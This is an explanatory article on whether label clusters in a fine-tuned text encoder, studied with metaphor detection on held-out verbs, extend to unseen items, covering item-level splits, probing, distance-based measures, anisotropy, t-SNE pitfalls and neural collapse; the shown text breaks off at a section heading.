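# Do the label clusters of a fine-tuned encoder extend to items it never saw in training?

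## The question and the terms it needs

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a word in its sentence, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The best-known encoders for text are BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019). Both learned by guessing hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers usually adapt an encoder to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled.

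A vector is also a point in a space with many dimensions, so two inputs can lie close together or far apart. After fine-tuning, inputs with the same label often gather in their own region, called a label cluster. This is unsurprising for the training examples, since training pushes them together. It is much less obvious that the clusters would also include words for which the encoder never received a labelled example, and the question here is whether they do.

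### From a sentence to a label

The task in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser, 2026) is to label a marked verb in a sentence 0 if it is literal or 1 if it is metaphorical. The paper's example is "The committee absorbed the cost", where "absorbed" is metaphorical because committees do not soak anything up. The same verb is literal in "The sponge absorbed the water".

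Their system starts with RoBERTa, which splits the sentence into pieces, some shorter than a word ("unraveled" may become "unravel" and "ed"), and computes a vector for each piece that also depends on the surrounding words. The average of the vectors for the verb's pieces is the representation of that verb in that sentence. A classifier head, one small layer, then predicts the label from the representation. For each label, the head has a list of weights, one per number in the representation. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results for each label, and converts the two sums into probabilities. Only the difference between the two lists affects the decision, so a linear head with two labels amounts to a single direction in the space and a cut-off point along it. Moving a representation at right angles to that direction doesn't change its label.

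Fine-tuning compares the head's probabilities with the right answer for each example and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Full fine-tuning adjusts the head and every layer of the encoder. An alternative that takes less compute freezes the encoder and trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared the two methods on ten image datasets. Full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on test data similar to the training data and 7% less accurate on data of a different kind. The paper's explanation, proved for a simple two-layer linear network, is that the encoder's lower layers change while the head is still learning, which distorts good pretrained features.

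Something similar could happen to words without labels. An encoder uses the same weights for all words, so adjusting them for "absorb" also moves the vectors of "devour". If "devour" is not in the labelled data, training includes no check on where its vectors end up.

### Items, instances and the leak in a random split

An item is a type, such as the verb "absorb", and an instance is one use of it in a sentence. Each instance has its own label, but most instances of an item tend to share the same one. In the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which Kurtyigit and colleagues used, "break" is metaphorical in 92% of its 25 training instances and "expect" in 8% of its 53. A system that only memorised each verb's most common label would do well on these two without learning anything general about metaphor.

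The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random share of the instances. Suppose a verb has 20 instances and each has a one-in-five chance of going to the test data. The chance that all 20 stay in the training data is 0.8 to the power of 20, about 1%, and the chance that all 20 go to the test data is negligible. The verb therefore appears in both the training and test data in about 99 splits out of 100. The test measures performance on new sentences with familiar verbs, so a classifier can score well by memorising which label each verb tends to take.

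Descriptions shared between training and test data inflate some systems' scores more than others. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) measured this effect on public purchase records from two US states, where the task is to give each line a product code. Gupta's company develops a product for this task, but anyone can rerun the figures. Organisations keep buying the same things, so a random split left about 61% of test lines with a description that also occurred in the training data. On the California records, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, coded 54.0% of the repeated descriptions correctly and 29.6% of the new ones. Part of that gap is probably selection, because the descriptions that a random split keeps out of the training data are mostly rare. When Gupta kept all lines with the same description on one side of the split, DistilBERT's overall accuracy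 fell only from 43.8% to 40.4%. A nearest-neighbour lookup, which copies the code of the most similar training line, lost 8.6 points. Under the random split, it could often copy the code of a line with the same description. Leakage may therefore inflate nearest-neighbour measures of label structure the most.

The remedy is to split the data by item. An item is exposed if the fine-tuning data contains labelled instances of it, and held out if the experimenter withheld them all. Kurtyigit and colleagues held out 30 verbs. These include "go" and "make", which must have appeared an enormous number of times in RoBERTa's pretraining data, though never with a metaphor label. Judging a vector by its neighbours also requires a reference set, the labelled vectors to compare it with. A held-out verb has to be missing from that set too, because otherwise its nearest neighbours may simply be other uses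 of the same verb.

### Instances, items, domains, labels

Experimenters can withhold four things from training, and the test generally gets harder from one to the next. In the easiest test, the random split, they withhold only instances, so every test sentence is new but every test verb appeared in training.

What follows is mainly about withholding whole items from training, a practice with a history in research on relations between words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) illustrates the danger, "lexical memorization", with the training pairs (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal). A classifier may learn from these only that "animal" is usually a good second word, and then accept any new pair that ends in it. A lexical split prevents this by giving the training and test data separate vocabularies.

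Testing a classifier on items that are only partly new can badly overstate how well it generalizes. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and others trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to decide whether one word names a broader category for another. Its accuracy was above 0.90 when only the broader word was missing from its training data, and below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were missing.

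A harder test is to withhold a whole domain or dataset from training, including its topics, style and annotators' habits. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) did this with collections of texts by language learners, labelled by the writer's proficiency level. Exam prompts tie topics to levels, so a classifier can score well by recognising the topic. When a whole collection is left out of training, relying on topic lowers its accuracy.

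Last, one can withhold labels from training. The head then has no output for the right answer, so one can only examine how the vectors are arranged. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (2024) used classes that a network had never seen in training and checked, among other things, whether each point's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class as the point.

A new domain is not always harder than new words. Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, compared random, new-word and new-domain splits of the same sets of word pairs. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With their best combined features and a non-linear classifier, the score on one dataset, K&H+N, fell from 0.986 on the random split to 0.817 on new words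 and 0.479 on a new domain. On another, BLESS, the new domain was easier than new words, with scores of 0.943, 0.738 and 0.815 in the same order, perhaps because a withheld domain can still share vocabulary with the rest. They used older word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, so these results can't be used to predict a fine-tuned encoder's scores.

### Why the head's accuracy does not settle it

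Kurtyigit and colleagues tested the whole system on held-out verbs and found an F1 of 0.672, against 0.817 for exposed verbs and about 0.5 for random guessing. But the head's score measures the arrangement of the vectors only indirectly, and it can overstate or understate how well they cluster.

A head can fail even when the vectors it reads are well organised. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Learning to Read Out*, using published pretraining snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B. After a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet", the model should assign "are" a higher probability than "is". At step 512, very early in pretraining, a fresh linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors was right nearly every time, while the model's own output layer was still at chance. To choose between the two words, the output layer can use only the difference between its weights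 for "are" and its weights for "is", and that difference did not yet line up with the direction that separated plural from singular.

In a more drastic case, Trivedi and Melwani (2026, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*) trained an image classifier on ten tasks in succession, and its accuracy on the first task dropped from 0.548 to exactly zero. When they froze the encoder and trained a new head on the first task's data, accuracy recovered to 0.415. This result comes from one network and one dataset, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports a similar one for image classifiers built by averaging separately trained copies. The original head got almost no correct answers on some classes, yet fresh linear classifiers did substantially better overall. In the same way, the literal and metaphorical uses of held-out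 verbs might form two clean groups that both fall on the same side of the head's cut-off.

A toy calculation makes the opposite error easier to see. In this example, each use is a vector of 768 numbers, the width of the smaller RoBERTa. The first number is +1 for every metaphorical use and −1 for every literal one. The other 767 stand for topic, tense and everything else, and vary at random, each with a variance of 1. A head that uses only the first number never makes a mistake. The average squared distance is 2 × 767 = 1,534 between two uses with the same label and 1,534 + 4 = 1,538 between two with different labels. Individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, far larger than the difference of 4. The nearest neighbours of a metaphorical use will therefore be literal almost as often as metaphorical, so there are virtually no label clusters even though the head is perfect.

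Real networks are less extreme, but a classifier can still recover a property from their vectors when the vectors are only weakly grouped by it. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) studied networks that model the interactions between atoms, and tested whether a material's crystal system, a property outside their training, could be recovered from their vectors. A trained classifier recovered it with an F1 (averaged over the classes) of 0.82. Agreement among nearest neighbours peaked at about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every neighbour shares the label. The two scores are not directly comparable, and the classifier was a flexible non-linear one, so the case differs somewhat from the toy example. Even so, the grouping is weak for a property that a classifier can recover so well.

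### Probing, with and without a trained classifier

Researchers who want to know what a representation contains have mostly used probing classifiers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method, in which researchers freeze the network, collect its representations, train a new classifier to predict some property from them, and treat its accuracy as evidence about the representations. But the accuracy also depends on the probe. Probes recover a good deal of information even from the vectors of a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used control tasks to show that probes can also memorise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes these as tasks that give every word type a random label, which stays the same at each occurrence. A probe can succeed at a control task only by memorising the label of each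 word, and for non-linear probes the gap in accuracy between the real task and the control task tended to be small.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, object that a trained probe gives a single score for both how well the data is represented and how well the classifier learned to predict from it. In their experiments, the accuracy of the same kind of classifier varied by as much as 8% between training runs. The choice of classifier also matters, since a linear probe will underrate a representation that needs a curved boundary. They therefore wanted to study the geometry of the representation directly. A geometric probe does this by inferring label structure from distances between vectors, without training a classifier.

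Another reason to prefer distances when studying clusters is that a linear probe would succeed in the toy example by finding the one informative number, just as the head did. Kurtyigit and colleagues therefore ask whether the organisation exists "independently of the learned classifier weights", and compare each verb's vector with its neighbours.

### What a positive answer would mean

If the held-out verbs fall in the right clusters after fine-tuning but did not before, the encoder has learned something from the labelled uses of other verbs that also applies to verbs it was not trained on. For example, it now places a metaphorical "devour" near a metaphorical "absorb". Memorising which label each verb tends to take cannot explain this, because the fine-tuning data had no labels for "devour".

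We would still not know which regularity it is. It might be the clash between a physical verb and an abstract object, or the vocabulary of newspaper finance pages, which describe costs as absorbed and inflation as rising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simple example of the same ambiguity. Word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may be picking up frequency instead.

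Finding this structure would also not show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those vectors, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. Such a mismatch is less likely in a fine-tuned encoder with a linear head, because the head reads the same vector that is used to find neighbours. But the head reads that vector along only one direction, and two uses of a verb may be neighbours mostly because they are similar in other directions.

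## How distance-based measures of label structure work

Two uses of a verb are neighbours only relative to some way of measuring distance, and the common ways can disagree. For two vectors u and v, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖u − v‖ = √ Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the i-th number in u, and Σᵢ adds up the terms for all positions. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors:

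cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the distance of u from the origin. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If all vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v). Otherwise the rankings can differ a lot.

### Counting neighbours

To find the neighbourhood purity of a vector x, take the k reference vectors nearest to it and count how many share its label. If m of them do,

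purity(x) = m / k.

Experimenters average purity over all test vectors, or first over the uses of each verb so that one frequent verb doesn't dominate. The k-NN probe uses the same k neighbours but assigns x the label that most of them have. With two labels and an odd k, the probe is right exactly when the purity for x is above one half. If a vector's neighbours were unrelated to its label, the average purity for each label would equal that label's share of the reference set, so experimenters need to compare purity with that share when one label is more common.

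In the following example, each vector has only two numbers. The reference set contains three literal uses and three metaphorical ones. The held-out use, at (2.4, 2.4), is literal.

| Reference vector | Label | Euclidean distance to (2.4, 2.4) | Cosine with (2.4, 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | metaphorical | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | literal | 2.78 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | literal | 2.78 | 0.71 |
| (5, 4) | metaphorical | 3.05 | 0.99 |
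| (4, 5) | metaphorical | 3.05 | 0.99 |
| (0, 0) | literal | 3.39 | undefined |

With Euclidean distance and k = 3, two of the three nearest vectors are literal, so purity is 2/3 and the k-NN probe predicts the correct label. With cosine similarity, all three nearest vectors are metaphorical, so purity is 0 and the probe predicts the wrong label. Cosine similarity is undefined for the vector at the origin, which has no direction.

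The choice of k matters just as much. With Euclidean distance, the probe is wrong for k = 1, right for k = 3 and wrong again for k = 5. At k = 6 the neighbourhood is the whole reference set, so every vector has a purity of 1/2 regardless of its position. This example deliberately places the probe on the border, but a held-out verb may well lie there too. The remedy is to report results for several values of k, all well below the number of reference vectors with the rarer label.

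### Comparing averages and spreads

The nearest-centroid rule replaces each label's reference vectors with their average, the centroid μ, and gives x the label whose centroid is closest. In the example, the centroids are (1/3, 1/3) and (13/3, 13/3). The held-out point is 2.92 from the literal centroid and 2.73 from the metaphorical one, so the rule wrongly labels it metaphorical.

The silhouette score, for which Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, give the formula, compares average distances instead. Let a be the average distance from x to the other vectors with its own label, and b the average distance to the vectors with the other label (with more than two labels, the smallest such average). Then

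silhouette(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means x is closer on average to another label than to its own. For the held-out point, a is 2.98 and b is 2.79, so its score is −0.07. The six reference vectors average 0.80 among themselves.

Class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV, describes two classes as wholes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define it as

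V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where Var₁ is the average squared distance of the first class's vectors from their mean μ₁, and Var₂ is the same for the second class. Small values mean tight classes that are far apart. In the example each class has a variance of 4/9 and the squared distance between the means is 32, so V = (8/9) / 64, or about 0.014.

That score is excellent, but it doesn't measure the held-out point. Adding that point to the literal class raises V to 0.049. Fine-tuning ought to produce a low CDNV among exposed verbs, more or less by design, so evidence about new verbs has to come from their own vectors.

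Some of these measures are stricter than others. In the earlier toy example, where only the first of 768 numbers carries the label, the vectors form virtually no clusters. Each class has a variance of 767, so V is (767 + 767) / (2 × 4), or about 192. Yet with 1,000 reference vectors per label, the nearest-centroid rule would label about 95% of new vectors correctly, because averaging removes most of the random variation from the centroids.

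The reason is that the nearest-centroid rule is itself a linear classifier. Write x·w for the sum of products Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. Expanding the squared distances shows that x is closer to μ₁ than to μ₂ exactly when

2x·(μ₁ − μ₂) > ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖².

With two labels, the nearest-centroid rule uses a direction and a cut-off point, just like a linear head. So if it classifies held-out verbs accurately, their labels line up with the direction between the centroids, but the verbs may still not lie in clusters. High purity is better evidence of clusters.

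### DirectProbe, step by step

Zhou and Srikumar designed DirectProbe to describe the room available to every boundary that separates the labels, whether straight or curved. The method relies on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The algorithm works as follows:

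1. Make every labelled vector a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring from centroid to centroid.
3. Check whether the convex hull of the two together would overlap a cluster with a different label.
4. If it would not, merge them. If it would, rule out that pair and try the next closest.
5. Stop when no permissible merge remains.

DirectProbe uses linear programming to test whether the convex hulls of two clusters overlap, because overlap in 768 dimensions can't be checked by eye. It looks for a direction w and an offset b such that w·x + b is at least 1 for every point in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. If such a w and b exist, a flat boundary separates the clusters, so their hulls do not overlap.

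On the six reference vectors, DirectProbe ends with two triangles, one per label. If an extra metaphorical use is added at (0.3, 0.3), inside the literal triangle, DirectProbe first merges (0, 0) with one of its two literal neighbours. It cannot then add the third literal point, because the completed triangle would contain the new metaphorical point. The metaphorical points can still all merge, so there are three clusters for two labels, and no straight line separates the labels.

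The result gives researchers three measures. The first is the number of clusters. If it equals the number of labels, each label has a single region and flat boundaries can separate every pair of regions. The second is the gap between the hulls of differently labelled clusters, which is twice the margin of a support vector machine (a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides). In the example, the gap is 4.95 without the intruder. The third is the number of test points labelled correctly when each is assigned to the cluster with the nearest hull. The held-out point is 2.69 from the literal triangle and 2.26 from the metaphorical one, so DirectProbe also mislabels it.

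Zhou and Srikumar tested the method on five language tasks with five encoders. Classifying items by nearest cluster was always more accurate than classifying them by single nearest neighbour, and on some tasks it was almost as accurate as the best of 21 trained classifiers. With BERT's vectors, the nearest-cluster method identified the role of a preposition with 76.6% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the best classifier. The gap was wider for the relation between two nouns, at 80.3% compared with 86.4%.

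The distances between hulls also helped predict which labels a classifier would confuse. In the preposition task, about 97% of the errors were between labels in the closest of three distance bands, which contained 555 of the 1,035 label pairs. In a task on grammatical dependencies, the closest band contained 99.97% of the errors and 928 of the 1,081 pairs. Because this band contained most of the pairs in both tasks, the error percentages overstate how well distance predicts confusion.

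DirectProbe still relies on classifiers, since it checks for overlap by searching for a linear boundary and computes each gap with a support vector machine. Its cluster count is also fragile, because a few points can evidently split a label into many clusters. On part-of-speech tagging, which has 17 labels, four encoders each produced 17 clusters, but the larger RoBERTa produced 1,487. Yet a linear classifier using that same encoder fitted 99.97% of the training examples, missing only about five of 16,860.

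### Cover's result and the meaning of a cluster count

In 24 of the 25 combinations of task and encoder, DirectProbe found exactly as many clusters as labels. This result alone is not strong evidence that the encoders organise words by label, because in a space with many dimensions, flat boundaries can separate even randomly assigned labels.

Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens in 1965. Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021), in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry*, give the formula for T points in N dimensions, coloured black or white, and a flat boundary through the origin. If the points are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent, the number of colourings that such a boundary can separate is

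C(T, N) = 2 Σ (T−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1.

T points have 2ᵀ possible colourings, so the chance that a random one is separable is C(T, N) / 2ᵀ. In two dimensions, three points have 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable colourings out of 8, and four points have 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 out of 16. In general, the chance is 1 up to T = N and exactly one half at T = 2N.

When N is large, random labels go sharply from nearly always separable to almost never separable as the number of points grows. According to *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016), a random colouring of fewer than (2 − ε)N points, for any fixed ε above 0, is separable with probability at least 1 − e^(−δN), where δ is a positive constant. For a BERT-sized space of 768 dimensions, N is effectively 769, because a boundary that need not pass through the origin has one extra number to adjust. By Cover's formula, random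 labels are then always separable with 769 points or fewer, about 98% of the time with 1,460 points, and about 2% of the time with 1,620.

DirectProbe compares two labels at a time, so the relevant T is the number of training points that carry either label. The preposition-role task has 4,282 training examples and 46 labels, or about 186 points for an average pair of labels. Any labelling would be separable at that size, so finding 46 clusters is very little evidence about BERT. The noun-relation task has about 1,600 points per pair, but it joins two word vectors end to end, which doubles the dimensions to 1,536 and keeps the task well below the threshold. Part-of-speech tagging averages about 1,980 points per pair in 768 dimensions. Random labels would normally not be separable there, so finding 17 clusters does reflect something about the encoder. These averages treat all labels as equally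 common. Pairs of frequent labels have more points, so their separability is stronger evidence about the encoder.

Real vectors may also not fill the space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's result to data on lower-dimensional structures. It divides the data into components and requires general position within each one. The threshold is then twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If all vectors lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, random labels would stop being separable at about 100 points, and a perfect separation of 1,000 points would be very unlikely by chance.

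In practice, vectors rarely lie exactly in a subspace. They may vary a lot in 50 directions and very slightly in the other 718, and a linear boundary can separate labels using even the slight variation. Such a boundary leaves only a tiny gap, so the gap is worth reporting with the count. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels is a more direct check.

If labels are random, neighbourhood purity stays at about the label's share of the reference set, however many dimensions there are. In a high-dimensional space, however, a linear head newly fitted to a few hundred uses of held-out verbs will separate those uses perfectly whatever their labels, so it has to be scored on uses that were left out of the fitting.

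### A few dimensions can decide who is a neighbour

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity both give more weight to numbers that are large or vary widely. If a few of the 768 numbers in an encoder's vector are much larger than the rest, they largely determine which vectors are neighbours. The vectors then lie in a narrow cone, or vary mostly along a few directions. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and its opposite isotropy.

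Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity. The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum over dimensions, so the contribution of dimension i is uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. In the last layer of RoBERTa, the average cosine between two random tokens was 0.745, and two of the 768 dimensions accounted for more than 90% of it.

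A large constant shared by every vector would raise all cosines without changing their ranking much. So Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the dominant dimensions and checked how well the remaining ones reproduced the original similarities. In RoBERTa's last layer, they removed three dimensions, and the remaining 765 explained only 30% of the variation in the original similarities. In BERT's second-to-last layer, they removed just one, and the rest explained less than 5%. They got similar results with Euclidean distance.

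These "rogue dimensions" respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, neither of which has much to do with metaphor. Zeroing them often changed the models' word predictions far less than their weight in the cosine would suggest. Two uses of a verb could therefore be neighbours because of dimensions that barely affect the model's predictions.

Standardisation was the most effective remedy. It subtracts each dimension's average over a large sample and divides by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarities with human ratings of word similarity, and standardisation improved the match in nearly every layer. Subtracting the average alone also helped, except in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Comparing the rank order of the numbers within each vector helped everywhere. Another method removes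 the few directions with the most variance, but with it the last layer of RoBERTa still matched the ratings about as badly as before.

The effect of such corrections depends on the encoder and the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardisation for sentences containing noun compounds. For BERT-type models, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98, so the order changed only moderately. For the language model LLaMA2, it was above 0.9 in three conditions and 0.65 in the fourth.

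Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, checks whether an encoder needs correcting by calculating the share of total variance in its highest-variance dimension. If variance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would have about 0.13%. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if the share was above 1%, and compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine's correlation with the correct answers by 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded ones, which include RoBERTa before any fine-tuning, the improvement was 0.055. Rank-based measures did best, and Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine.

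Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

That last result is a reason for caution with fine-tuned encoders, whose leading direction may encode the label. Mickus and Attieh argue that clusters and isotropy conflict in principle, because clusters need short distances between items that share a label, while isotropy, on their account, needs all distances to be large. When they trained four sets of vectors on classification tasks, silhouette scores rose as isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. They measured only the vectors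 being trained, not new data.

The general claim that tight clusters conflict with isotropy is too strong, because three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle vary equally in every direction of the plane. But the conflict does arise with two labels in 768 dimensions, because two tight clusters differ along only one line. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites an earlier finding that greater isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering.

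Even standardisation can erase clusters. Suppose the first number in the 768-number toy example were +30 or −30 instead of +1 or −1. The average squared distance would be 1,534 between two vectors with the same label and 5,134 between two with different labels, so the clusters would be clear. Standardisation shrinks the first number back to +1 or −1, which removes the clusters even though no vector has lost any information. A fine-tuned encoder probably spreads the label over many of its numbers, so the damage should usually be smaller, but the risk is a good reason to report purity both before and after correction. The averages and standard deviations should come from the reference set, and the same values should be used for the held-out verbs.

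### Hubs, layers, pooling and scale

Some vectors, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs occur in many kinds of data, and *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists speech recognition, recommendation and multimedia retrieval among the areas where they have harmed nearest-neighbour methods.

Hubs can arise from differences in vector length. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, vectors that point in random directions are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between two of them is close to the sum of their squared lengths. Two vectors of length 2 are therefore about √8 apart, but each is about √5 from any vector of length 1. A vector near the centre of the cloud can thus be closer to all the outlying vectors than they are to one another.

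If a few metaphorical reference vectors are hubs, they will appear in the neighbourhoods of both literal and metaphorical uses, and average purity will depend heavily on the labels of those few vectors. Counting how often each reference vector appears among the k nearest neighbours of the test vectors reveals such hubs. Corrections include local scaling, which measures the distance between two vectors relative to how far each is from its own near neighbours. Mutual proximity gives higher similarity to pairs in which each vector is close to the other compared with its distances to other vectors. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) lowers the similarity scores of hubs by subtracting each vector's average similarity to its nearest neighbours from the cosine.

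Distance-based measures also depend on which layer the vectors come from. Zhou and Srikumar found that in BERT, the distance between labels and the accuracy of the best classifier both rose through the layers and then fell towards the end. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that much of the apparent decline in late layers disappeared once they corrected for rogue dimensions. For a fine-tuned classifier, the natural choice is the vector passed to the classification head. An experimenter who tries all twelve layers and reports the best one should choose it using exposed verbs, because choosing it using the held-out verbs would make them an unfair test.

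Pooling combines the vectors of several word pieces into one, usually by averaging. An average over a whole sentence includes full stops and the first position, where rogue dimensions are most active. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.564 for other tokens. Kurtyigit and colleagues averaged only the pieces of the verb, which mostly avoids this problem, although the verb's vector still depends on the surrounding tokens.

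The simplest distortion is a change in overall scale. If fine-tuning doubled every vector, all Euclidean distances and DirectProbe gaps would double, but the arrangement of the points would stay the same. Purity, the nearest-centroid rule, the silhouette score and CDNV would not change, because they depend only on rankings or ratios of distances. Before comparing gaps between two encoders, or between one encoder before and after fine-tuning, one should divide each gap by a typical distance in its own space, such as the average distance between random pairs.

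### Labels without clusters

Poor scores on all these measures do not prove that the label is missing from the vectors. Suppose that literal uses fill a small disc around the origin and metaphorical uses lie on a wide ring around it. Both centroids are at the origin, so the nearest-centroid rule cannot separate the classes and CDNV requires dividing by zero. A linear head also fails, even though distance from the origin fully determines the label. In two dimensions, purity would detect this structure, because points on a densely filled ring have other ring points as neighbours.

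In 768 dimensions, even purity can miss a clear difference between labels. If literal vectors have length 1 and metaphorical ones length 2, with random directions, the calculation above implies that the nearest neighbours of every vector are literal. Literal uses then have a purity of 1 and metaphorical uses a purity of 0. With equal numbers of each, the average is one half, the same as for random labels, although length alone separates the classes. Cosine similarity is no better, because it discards length. Reporting purity separately for each label would at least reveal the values of 1 and 0.

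A linear head cannot use a code of this kind, so fine-tuning with such a head does little to make the encoder produce one for exposed verbs. Held-out verbs are less constrained, and their labels might still be encoded in a form that cannot be detected with the head or from the neighbours. Only a flexible non-linear probe would find them, and such probes risk memorising the labels.

### Why plots are weak evidence

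Papers often support a claim about clusters with a two-dimensional plot in which each input is a dot coloured by its label. Such a plot has to distort distances, because up to 769 points can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but at most three can in two dimensions.

The most popular method for plotting text and image vectors is probably t-SNE. It converts distances in the original space into pairwise similarities, then arranges points on the page so that their similarities match the original ones as closely as possible. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves, under certain assumptions, that if the data consist of well-separated clusters, the plot will show them.

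It is unsafe to infer the structure of the data from a t-SNE plot. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the original distances are almost all equal, yet the plot shows two distinct clusters. In another example, the data separate easily into two clusters except for one deliberately placed point, and the plot shows a shapeless blob. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) found more cases in which t-SNE failed to show real clusters, and tried various settings and optimisation methods on them.

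*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how researchers use these plots, found that they commonly treat the distance between two clusters as meaningful, although t-SNE and the similar method UMAP do not preserve it. Many other researchers look for clusters with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance. The review considers PCA poorly suited to finding clusters, and in an encoder with rogue dimensions those directions may mostly reflect punctuation and position.

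Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, show how easily plots can support opposite readings. They used t-SNE to plot how three sizes of GPT-2 separate prompts by task. In a plot with four tasks, they found clearer separation in the middle-sized model than in the largest, and suggested that larger models may form more abstract representations. In another plot, with three tasks and a slightly different neighbour setting, they found the clearest separation in the largest model and described a steady improvement with size. They also trained linear classifiers to recognise the task from the original vectors, with accuracies of 67%, 60% and 73% from the smallest model to the largest. The middle model did worst, although it had looked better separated than the smallest in the second plot.

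## Theory: when clusters in training data should extend to new data

Distance-based measures can test whether label clusters include new inputs, but they give no reason to expect it. The theory that might provide one developed from work on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They observed it in image classifiers that they kept training after the models had stopped making mistakes on the training data.

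### Neural collapse in four parts

In the review *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli (2022) lists four parts of the phenomenon, all of which concern the vectors that the head takes as input. In this literature, a class is the set of inputs with the same label.

1. The spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so all the training vectors with one label approach their mean.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With k classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(k − 1). Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
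3. The head's list of weights for each class comes to point the same way as that class's mean.
4. The head's decisions come to match the nearest-centroid rule.

The second part is trivial when there are only two labels, such as literal and metaphorical. Two means always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint, at equal distances from it, so their cosine measured from that midpoint is −1 even in an untrained network. More generally, Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if any k vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(k − 1), whatever their arrangement. Some earlier evidence for neural collapse, including Abrahao's own, relied on that average and is therefore weak.

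The usual explanation of collapse treats every training vector as a free variable that training can move anywhere. For a fixed head, replacing the vectors of one class with their mean never raises the average loss (the error that training minimises). With an added penalty on long vectors, the replacement lowers the sum of loss and penalty, so collapse is the best solution. But this explanation leaves out the inputs, so it gives no prediction for a sentence with a new verb.

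### The argument that clustering extends

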